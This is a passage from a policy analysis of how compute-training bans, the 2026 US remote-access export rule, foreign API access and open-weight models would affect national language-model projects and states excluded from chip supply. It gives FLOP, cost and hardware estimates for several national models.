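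Light fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, most often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This takes much less memory than changing every weight. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adding Welsh to an open model in this way. It also describes using replay, which means mixing material the model already handles into the new training so that the model doesn't lose old skills. Light fine-tuning works well for terminology, style and languages the model already partly knows, but less well for teaching many new facts.

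In continued pre-training, the developer resumes a model's original training process on new text, usually many billions of tokens, and can also extend the tokeniser. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (*Curió-Edu 7B*, 2025) made Curió 7B by training an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese. That takes about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22.

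The same 100 billion tokens cost ten times as much on a 70-billion-parameter model, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The 16 H100s needed to hold such training in memory could finish the adaptation in 76 days at 40% of peak speed. At the late-2024 rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $58,000. Pre-training the hospital's model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 150 times as much as the adaptation, and would cost about $8.8 million at the same price. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that all the computing behind a model comes to 1.2 to 4 times the final run, so the total computing cost could reach $35 million, excluding staff and data.

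Real projects come reasonably close to these figures. Singapore's SEA-LION team used about 76,000 chip-hours to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 billion more tokens and then teach it to follow instructions. The calculation gives 58,000 chip-hours for the training on extra tokens alone. At $2 an hour, 76,000 chip-hours cost about $150,000. ISSAI (2026), the Kazakh research institute that built the model KazLLM, puts Singapore's commitment to the whole SEA-LION programme at about $52 million. Most of that money must pay for things other than this training run, such as staff, data and other models.

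For many languages, the supply of text limits training before the supply of chips does. The Kazakh institute collected, translated and generated just over 150 billion tokens for KazLLM, in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish (ISSAI, 2024). To reach 10^24 FLOP in one pass through 150 billion tokens, a model would need to use more than a trillion parameters on each token. A state with a small language that trains a large model from scratch will therefore train it mostly on text in other languages.

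### Seven national projects

The FLOP figures below come from multiplying parameters and tokens, with two exceptions. The developers of Apertus 1.0 published their own total, and the range for the German model Soofi S assumes its chips ran at 20% to 40% of peak speed.

| Project | Training | Chips | FLOP | Reported outcome | Bans exceeded (10^24, 10^25, 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KazLLM 70B, Kazakhstan | Adapted from Llama | 64 H100s | Up to 6.3 × 10^22 | Beat open models in Kazakh in its developers' tests | None |
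| SEA-LION v3 70B, Singapore | Adapted from Llama | 128 H100s and 64 H200s | 8.4 × 10^22 | Next version cut to 27 billion parameters to make it cheaper to run | None |
| Latam-GPT, Latin America | Adapted from Llama | 128 H200s | 1.3 × 10^23 | Released in June 2026 without test results | None |
| Soofi S, Germany | From scratch | Up to 512 B200s | 4 to 8 × 10^23 | Open German and English model, trained in seven weeks | None |
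| YandexGPT 5 Lite, Russia | From scratch | Not published | 7.4 × 10^23 | Matched or beat similar-sized foreign models on several of Yandex's tests | None |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, Switzerland | Adapted from Apertus 1.0 | 2,048 GH200s | 9 × 10^23 | Better than version 1.0 on nearly every test | None |
| Apertus 1.0 70B, Switzerland | From scratch | 4,096 GH200s | 6.7 × 10^24 | Trained on text in more than 1,000 languages | 10^24 |

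The Latam-GPT figure is based on the plan in *LatamGPT* (Florez, 2026) to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, by vgaraujov, reports roughly 230 billion words of regional text, which is consistent with that token count. Florez's estimate of six days on 128 chips is too optimistic, since the run would take about a month at 40% of peak speed. The total for Apertus 1.0 comes from *Apertus* (2025), and the hardware details for Soofi S come from *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

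YandexGPT 5 Lite, which the Russian technology company Yandex released in 2025, is the most relevant case for an excluded state because the United States has restricted chip exports to Russia since 2022. The model has only 8 billion parameters, but Yandex trained it on about 15.3 trillion tokens, which would have occupied roughly 240 H100s for 90 days. A large company in a restricted state can evidently still obtain that much computing power, though the example doesn't show that it could obtain ten times more.

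Kazakhstan's project needed more computing power than its own institute had. Nazarbayev University reports that one round of training would have taken three years on the institute's A100 server but took 50 days on eight rented cloud servers with eight H100s each. If suppliers had refused to sell Kazakhstan chips or rent it cloud servers, the project would have been legal under every threshold in the table but barely possible.

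None of the seven projects would break a ban at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A ban at 10^24 would have stopped Apertus 1.0, which used nearly seven times that much compute, and would leave Apertus 1.5 and YandexGPT 5 Lite little room to grow. Small models and adaptations of existing models can also exceed 10^24 FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026) calculates that Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. According to NVIDIA, the Italian company iGenius developed Colosseum 355B, a model for finance and other regulated industries, by training an existing model on about 2.5 trillion more tokens. For a model with 355 billion parameters, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

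A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP spares all of these projects, but perhaps not their successors. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches that limit after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and Qwen3's developers already used 36 trillion. Only a threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves national projects of this kind plenty of room to grow.

Whether a ban at 10^24 would harm ordinary users depends on why a state trains from scratch. Lu and colleagues, several of whom worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, explain why Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch and why Switzerland did the same with Apertus. Switzerland had a new public supercomputer and wanted to show that developers could build a large model while respecting the rights of the people whose text they used. Singapore wanted to learn how to train models, and the licence of Meta's first Llama model prohibited commercial use. Once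 open models with better licences appeared, Singapore switched to adapting them.

Both states trained from scratch even though their hospitals and offices could have had a useful model without it. Apertus's large improvement in Romansh came from targeted post-training, which is far cheaper than pre-training. A ban at 10^24 would therefore take away some national control over data and design, but ordinary users would lose much less as long as someone else published a good base model to adapt.

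### How rules count changes to an existing model

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter about adapting models than about building new ones. Its 10^23 FLOP limit on changing existing models applies even to continued pre-training on trillions of tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the limit allows about 240 billion tokens. SEA-LION's 200 billion would fit but would need approval, which the draft requires above 10^22 FLOP. Latam-GPT's 300 billion would exceed the limit, and Apertus 1.5 would use about nine times the limit.

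This produces an odd result for Latam-GPT, because inspectors could approve training a new 70-billion-parameter model from scratch but would have to refuse the adaptation, which takes less than a sixth of the computation. Florez also estimated that training the new model on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit of 10^24 for new models. Scher and colleagues have a reason for the difference, since Llama 3.1 had already received more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training and an adapted version would probably be more capable than the new model. That greater capability would also make it more useful to a school or a hospital.

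The draft's list of possible exceptions doesn't include language projects, so a national project would have to ask for an exception. The definitions also don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. If each run counts separately, a developer could split 300 billion tokens between two runs and stay within the limit.

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50 times the compute used for the 100-billion-token adaptation. Even Colosseum's 2.5 trillion extra tokens are only about 31% of the 8 trillion used to train its base model.

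If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose a systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The second threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the adaptation that took 4.2 × 10^22 would exceed it. A company that modifies a model can therefore take on legal duties because the developer did not disclose how much compute it used for training.

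These duties are usually light. The company has to document its changes, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy. They are much heavier if the original model posed a systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

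*Thomson* (2026), a report on national models built by continued training, uses the EU's method of calculating training compute from the chips used. During each stage of reinforcement learning, another 32 B200s ran a model that scored the answers, and the developers counted those chips too. This method therefore includes some inference that the rule of six operations per parameter would leave out.

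A supplier club could not simply copy the EU's one-third test. A third of Grok 4's training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so if a model of that size had open weights, the test would let an excluded state add more training than went into any of the national models above. The MIRI draft's fixed limit avoids this problem, but it restricts work such as Latam-GPT. A club could set a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP for adaptation, which would allow every adaptation in the table. But it would also allow a developer trying to make an existing model more dangerous to use ten times as much computation as the MIRI draft does.

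### Whether frontier models make national ones unnecessary

If frontier models already work well in most languages, a state loses little when a threshold stops it from training its own. The narrowing gaps in OpenAI's tests support this argument. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* argues that large companies can also adapt their products to a region cheaply if they see a market there. Latam-GPT's initial funding was about $550,000.

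National models also fall behind quickly. *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*, a notice from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, describes the Basque public model as performing close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By February 2026, when its developers received more computing time to improve it, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released much better models.

But bigger models aren't always better at small languages. Xu and colleagues tested their models on 911 difficult translations. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus got 12 right (1.32%), more than Google Translate or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, while the 70-billion-parameter version got six. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is best, but all of them got nearly all of the translations wrong.

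Frontier models can also help a state build its own national model. KazLLM's developers used GPT-4o to translate training text, according to Astana Hub's *KazLLM project in 2024*. An excluded state without access to such a model would have to use a weaker translator, and its national model would probably be worse as a result.

The reply therefore works best for states that can buy what they need abroad. A Chilean hospital can use a frontier model in Spanish and may not need Latam-GPT. An excluded state would depend on the same countries that refuse it chips, and the risk of being cut off is one of its main reasons for training its own model. Multilingual open-weight models suit it better, since it can keep the weights and adapt them on as few as 16 chips. For that state's schools and hospitals, a limit on changing existing models could matter more than a ban on training large new ones.

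## Foreign cloud and API access as a substitute for domestic chips

The argument's fourth premise is that excluded states can still obtain models to run. One way is to use computers in another country. A hospital without suitable chips can send its notes to a foreign provider's model through an API, or it can rent chips abroad and run its own model. Suppliers like this arrangement because they can end a service at any time but can't recall a chip they have sold. The main weakness for the hospital is that it can lose access at any time.

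### Buying answers or renting chips

An API provider chooses the software on its chips, so it knows without inspection whether they are training a model. A company that rents out chips doesn't, because the customer chooses the software. A US rule proposed in 2024 to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers drew a similar distinction. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, it covered services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined".

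*Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, says the Chinese company INF Tech rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. If they were B200s running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three-quarters of GPT-4's training compute. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the deal in 2025, described the company's work as AI for finance and drug research. Those are civil uses, but a rental contract would not stop a customer from training a general model on the same chips.

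In a middle arrangement, the customer uploads the weights of its own model and the provider runs them. The hospital could fine-tune a model once, on 16 rented chips, and have a foreign company serve it from then on. This suits a training-only restriction because the provider doesn't need power meters or re-run records to rule out training. A customer could still use the model's answers to train another model elsewhere, though the provider would see how many answers the model had generated.

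### Cost, speed and current models

For a whole country, using a foreign API costs about as much as owning chips. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for its V3 model. At those prices, and with the usual mix of input and output, the state of 50 million people would pay about $67 million a year for its 10,000 tokens per person per day. The 8,700 H100s it would need for the busiest hour cost about $300 million, or more than four years of API bills, not counting buildings and electricity. Since AI chips last only a few years, owning them would save little.

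A provider can match these costs partly because it serves customers in many time zones, so its chips stay in use when it is night in one country. The customer also avoids a large investment in power. Under heavy use, at a million tokens per person per day, the state's 350,000 H100s would draw about 350 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station.

An API customer benefits from better models and better chips as soon as the provider upgrades, without any effort, while a state that can't replace its H100s benefits only from better models. The hospital could use GPT-6 Astra for about $50 a day at the rates Willison used to price the Navier–Stokes search, plus a charge for the notes the model reads. It would get a far better model than the 70-billion-parameter one and need no engineers to maintain it.

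The distance to a foreign data centre matters little for many uses. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers 10,000 kilometres in about 0.05 seconds, so the round trip adds about a tenth of a second to a summary that takes about 11 seconds to produce. The delay is more awkward in spoken conversation, where people usually reply within about 0.2 seconds, and is too long for controlling a fast machine on a factory floor. Broken connections are a bigger problem than delay. In March 2024, damage to undersea cables off West Africa disrupted internet service in about a dozen countries.

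### Confidential records and foreign courts

An API provider normally has to process a hospital's patient notes as readable text. Keeping the servers in the hospital's country doesn't fully protect the notes if the provider is American. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a French senator that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never be handed to US authorities without French approval.

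A court can also change how long a provider keeps data. In May 2025 an American judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and did not affect API customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. A hospital could have avoided it by having such a contract.

Some AI chips, including the H100, can reduce the exposure by processing data in a protected area of the hardware that the data centre's staff can't read. A state that distrusted the provider's government would still have to trust the American company that designed the chip. The protection also does nothing to keep the service running.

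### Who can't buy, and who has lost access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of places where they offer API access, and all three lists omit China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The lists don't include reasons for the omissions. When OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, it told developers in its notice only that it did not support their region.

Anthropic has given fuller reasons for its ban, which it extended in September 2025 to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. It argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use its models for military work or to build competing ones. Under the ban, the Chinese-owned factory in Hungary that needs a licence for its weld-inspection chips can't use Anthropic's models instead. China restricts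 foreign models too. Since August 2023 it has required a security assessment for many generative AI services offered to the Chinese public.

Customers have also lost services that they already had:

| Date | What customers lost | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | GitHub restricted developers' accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea | US sanctions | Until January 2021 for Iran |
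| March 2024 | Microsoft began ending dozens of cloud products for companies in Russia | EU sanctions | No end date |
| July 2024 | OpenAI blocked API traffic from China | Unsupported region | No end date |
| July 2025 | Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner | EU sanctions | About a week |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came under export controls | US export controls | 18 days |

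The Nayara case is the most worrying for a state that thinks it is safe. The EU had sanctioned the Indian refiner because Russia's Rosneft owned nearly half of it, but neither India nor the United States had. An American company still cut off Nayara's services because of European law, and restored them only after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Such cases are rare among the millions of organisations that use foreign cloud services, but they mainly affect customers with links to sanctioned states. Those states are also the most likely targets of a supplier club.

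Even a willing provider needs a way to get paid. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, so a Russian clinic's card can't pay a foreign API bill. Permission from the supplier's government may not secure access either. In September 2022 the US Treasury broadened its exemption for internet services provided to people in Iran, explicitly including automated translation and online learning. American AI companies could have used that exemption or sought a wider one, but the three large providers still leave Iran off their lists of supported countries.

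Providers can be more selective than this. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled particular cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance. It left its other contracts with the ministry in place. Similarly, a provider could refuse to serve an excluded state's army but still serve its hospitals. It would have to know its customers well, and a company that earns little from a country has no strong reason to make that effort.

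An excluded state can also buy API access from Chinese developers, who sell it cheaply and in many countries that OpenAI does not serve. That makes the fourth premise fairly secure for a state that only the United States and its allies exclude. It would be much less secure under the MIRI draft, whose coalition includes China.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, American export law did not restrict most remote access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but Gear Live reports that the Senate had not voted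 on its version by the summer.

Defenders of the fourth premise consider the denial of chips tolerable because chips can still be rented abroad, but American policymakers increasingly regard such rental as evasion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the limits on shipments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says its new rule is meant to prevent such circumvention.

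The rule's summary mentions only training, but in the background section the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the rule targets computing power sufficient for "training or running" such models, and lists dangers, such as cyber-espionage and disinformation, for which running a model may be enough. The Bureau itself therefore describes the rule as restricting more than training.

A cluster at the licence trigger of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, could do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. That is enough for all of the seven national language projects except Apertus 1.0. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take the same cluster over two years. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they would total about seven times the trigger.

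For inference, the allowance covers many more light users with newer chips, because TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic and not how efficiently it answers requests. While 760 H100s could serve 11 million light users, about 330 B200s reach the trigger and could serve more than 140 million on an average day, at the speed Epoch AI estimates for chips of that generation. Heavy use by agents would exhaust the allowance much sooner. A Chinese company with as many employees as Meta, using tokens at the same rate, would need new chips equivalent to about 1,300 H100s. Office work and programming alone would put it over the trigger, unless it saved enough by reusing stored text.

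How much ordinary use this spares also depends on whether the 12 million limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. The background section refers to computing power for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster describes a total supplied to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre in Malaysia could rent 700 H100s to each of several Chinese companies without a licence. If it applies to the total, 100 Chinese hospitals and factories renting eight chips each would exceed it.

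One feature of the rule does favour inference, so the rule may burden training more than its wording suggests. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together only if they are linked, meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A company could serve customers from 20 separate sites with 700 H100s each, because one customer's request doesn't depend on another's. To pre-train a model across those sites, it would have to connect them, and then they would probably count as one.

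SemiAnalysis similarly appears to think that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run their models overseas, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would leave much of the inference abroad, but the training would run on chips that no foreign supplier can switch off.

The early commercial effects have been less selective. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. It also describes banks suspending loans for data centres with Chinese tenants, and operators trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis put delayed or cancelled cloud business at $12.58 billion. Much of this evidence is second-hand and covers only the first two weeks, when companies tend to be most cautious. Data centres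 that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case.

Local buyers in those countries are also affected, because they now need licences for the chips themselves. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian hospital may therefore find it easier to rent chips from an American cloud company than to buy its own, which would make it more dependent on a service that Washington can interrupt.

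The limit of 760 H100s is more than anyone in most arms-embargoed states is likely to rent. The group has over 20 members, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) lists Libya and Sudan among them. A Sudanese hospital that wanted to rent eight chips abroad would be far below the limit, but it would have difficulty finding a provider willing to do business with it.

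### The recommender exemption

BIS exempts only one civil use by name, commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent any number of chips in Singapore to predict what its customers will buy, but a Chinese hospital group would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to read scans.

The distinction works as a judgement about purpose, but it is hard to defend as a line between training and inference. Recommenders learn continually from new clicks and purchases, so an exemption that is useful to a shop presumably has to cover training. BIS could make the same judgement about medical imaging, translation or fraud detection, none of which obviously threatens security more than a video feed does.

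A longer list of exempt uses would spare more people, but someone would have to check each customer's purpose. That would be difficult because the same chips can recommend videos by day and generate training data for a language model at night, and newer recommenders increasingly use the same kind of model as chatbots. The list would also miss new uses, since an official writing one in 2022 would probably not have thought to include software agents. Exempting every customer below a set limit would protect unforeseen uses too, but a developer could hide among the small customers.

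### Whether the rule reaches API access

BIS says the control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power. A broad reading would include a Chinese company that buys answers from a model abroad, since it has indirect access to the chips that produce them, while a narrow reading would treat the company as buying text. The law firm Wiley notes that BIS has long held that no export occurs when foreigners use software on an American server without receiving its code. Wiley thinks the rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely reverse it.

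The broad reading would be awkward to apply, because a chip that serves an API handles requests from many customers at once. Suppose Chinese customers account for 5% of the work on a fleet of 20,000 H100s. They would be using the equivalent of 1,000 chips, which is above the trigger, although none of them could run their own software on the chips. A cautious provider might refuse all Chinese customers. A restriction aimed only at training would leave API access unrestricted, as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule did.

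The location of the chips matters as well as the kind of service. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials can inspect those chips and cut off their power, so there is some case for allowing this even though it looks like an oversight.

### Why suppliers distrust even API access

Suppliers have reason to worry even about customers who only use a frontier model through an API, because those customers can send it many questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. This is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

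At an average of 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. Training the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/500 of its pre-training and too little to break any of the proposed bans on new training runs. The exchanges are also easy to hide in ordinary traffic, since a state of 50 million people averaging 1.5 requests each per day would send that many in about five hours.

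On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. They have a point, since American developers also train small models on the outputs of their larger ones, and Kazakhstan's KazLLM team used GPT-4o to translate its training text. The American complaint is about permission and scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

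One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a club that denies frontier training but sells unlimited model outputs gives away much of what it meant to withhold. The second account seems more plausible, because DeepSeek and its rivals have published training methods of their own that developers elsewhere have adopted. But even a moderate benefit would be enough to make suppliers watch their API customers closely.

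The precautions also affect honest customers. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for an official identity document from a supported country before they can use some of its models. It also hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models, partly to protect its competitive position, so a doctor can't check every step behind a suggested diagnosis. The country lists exclude hospitals in unsupported countries that follow the rules, but they did not stop the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused. A determined laboratory can get around the lists by opening thousands of false accounts.

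Suppliers also withhold their strongest models from nearly everyone. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 generally but reserves Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. These limits make little difference to a hospital writing discharge summaries, but a vaccine laboratory in an excluded state would lose more, because it would probably never get the approval that a similar laboratory in Boston could apply for.

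### What would make a guarantee credible

O'Keefe's plan for subsidised access would almost make access a right, but only for member states. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition decides what access non-members get. Nuclear suppliers have made similar offers of reactor fuel, which have the same problem that the supplier can change its mind.

A company's promise to maintain service gives its foreign customers only partial protection. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. A lawsuit could delay a suspension, and the backup would help if Microsoft lost. But Microsoft would still have to obey a final order, so a firmer guarantee would have to bind the government that issues such orders.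 A treaty could limit the grounds for suspension to, say, evidence of prohibited training, and require several months' notice and a decision by a body that the supplier doesn't control.

Buying from several providers protects a state only to the extent that they act independently. Suppose each of three providers has a 10% chance of cutting the state off in a given year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand, if their decisions are unrelated, but close to one in ten if they belong to a supplier club that acts together.

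The state could instead keep a small reserve of chips at home for essential services. Suppose it has 500 hospitals, each producing 2,000 summaries a day with the 70-billion-parameter model. If the chips ran at 10% of peak speed, the hospitals would need 57 H100s on average and about 140 in the busiest hour. Buying 140 would cost roughly $5 million. In 90 days of training, those 140 chips could perform about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of even the MIRI draft's limit for new models. A supplier worried only about frontier training could sell them without much risk.

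A supplier that wants to use the threat of withdrawal to bring the state into an agreement may not want to sell it a reserve of chips, because the reserve would weaken that threat. The supplier also can't credibly promise to keep hospitals running while using the service as leverage. Even with the chips, the state would need a model whose weights it could keep after the foreign provider left.

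## Open-weight models on domestic hardware

A state that can't rely on foreign services can download an open-weight model and run it on its own hardware. Nobody can recall the weights once the state has copied them, so this looks like the strongest support for the fourth premise, that excluded states can still obtain models to run. But the state depends on others to keep publishing good models, and it needs chips to run them.

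### How far open models trail closed ones

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag behind closed models on a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Kimi scored 337, and the best closed model on public sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 93 days, the time since an earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

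Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months in 2023 to 2025. This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. The private figure is probably the better guide for a hospital, whose notes don't resemble any public test. Even so, a hospital running the best open model would have had performance close to that of the best closed model from less than a year earlier.

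### From a gaming card to three servers

Small models reach a given level of ability soon after large ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers tend to tune small models for particular tests. Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that in roughly 18 months the same card will run a model that matches GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model released in June 2026.

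That card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B occupies about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and the card can read that much from memory about 130 times a second. The model would take roughly four seconds to write a 500-token discharge summary, and perhaps two more to process the notes. One gaming card could therefore produce the hospital's 2,000 daily summaries in a little over three hours, provided the model answered without long reasoning.

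A workstation can hold a much better model. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, enough for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 4 bits per weight. The model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token, so the machine could generate up to about 100 tokens a second for one user.

Kimi K3, released in July, is far larger. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). At exactly 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They are larger because the format adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights and Moonshot left some parts of the model, such as the attention layers, at higher precision.

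Twenty H100s could barely hold those files, leaving almost no memory for users' requests. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would leave 360 gigabytes for working data and cost about $800,000 at the chips' release price. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, at 288 gigabytes each, would also be enough. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for efficient service, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

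Each token takes about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP, so 24 H100s running at 10% of their peak speed could process about 11,500 tokens a second, or a billion a day. That would serve 100,000 people at 10,000 tokens each a day, or 40,000 if the machines had to meet demand in the busiest hour. The table applies the same calculation to the state of 50 million people. The scores and parameter counts come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models. Its ranking uses a different scale from Raschka's.

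| Model | Score | Total and active parameters | H100s needed to hold the weights | H100s for 50 million light users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | 20 (mostly 4-bit) | 12,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 552 billion, 16 billion | 7 (8-bit) | 1,900 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 753 billion, 40 billion | 10 (8-bit) | 4,600 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 27 billion, all active | 1 (8-bit) | 3,100 |

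DeepSeek's model would need the fewest chips to serve a whole country, although it needs seven times as many as Qwen's to run at all. Kimi, the best open model, would need 12,000 H100s on average and 30,000 in the busiest hour. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000, so a supplier that provided enough chips for everyone in the country to use Kimi would provide nearly enough for that run.

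A single hospital could hardly justify buying the machine. The hospital's summaries come to 7 million tokens a day, less than 1% of what 24 H100s could process. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. The summaries would cost about $33 a day at those prices, plus the cost of the reasoning K3 always generates before answering. Hosting the largest models domestically makes sense for a ministry or a group of hospitals that can share the chips.

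The machine would also exceed the limit for the MIRI draft's exemption, which is set at the processing speed of 16 H100s. But 24 of Nvidia's H20s could hold the model and stay under that limit, because together they perform only as many operations a second as four H100s.

### Chips from Huawei and from smugglers

Huawei makes the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C has nearly 80% of an H100's peak speed and 128 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold Kimi K3. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot tested K3 on other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. Chinese hardware can now train large models too. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that in October 2022 it would have been inconceivable for Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on domestic chips.

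The difficulty for an excluded state is getting Huawei to sell it Ascend chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of them that year and deliver most or all of them within China. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C Ascend chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which would put 2025 output above Kessler's maximum. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified the bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricts from export to China.

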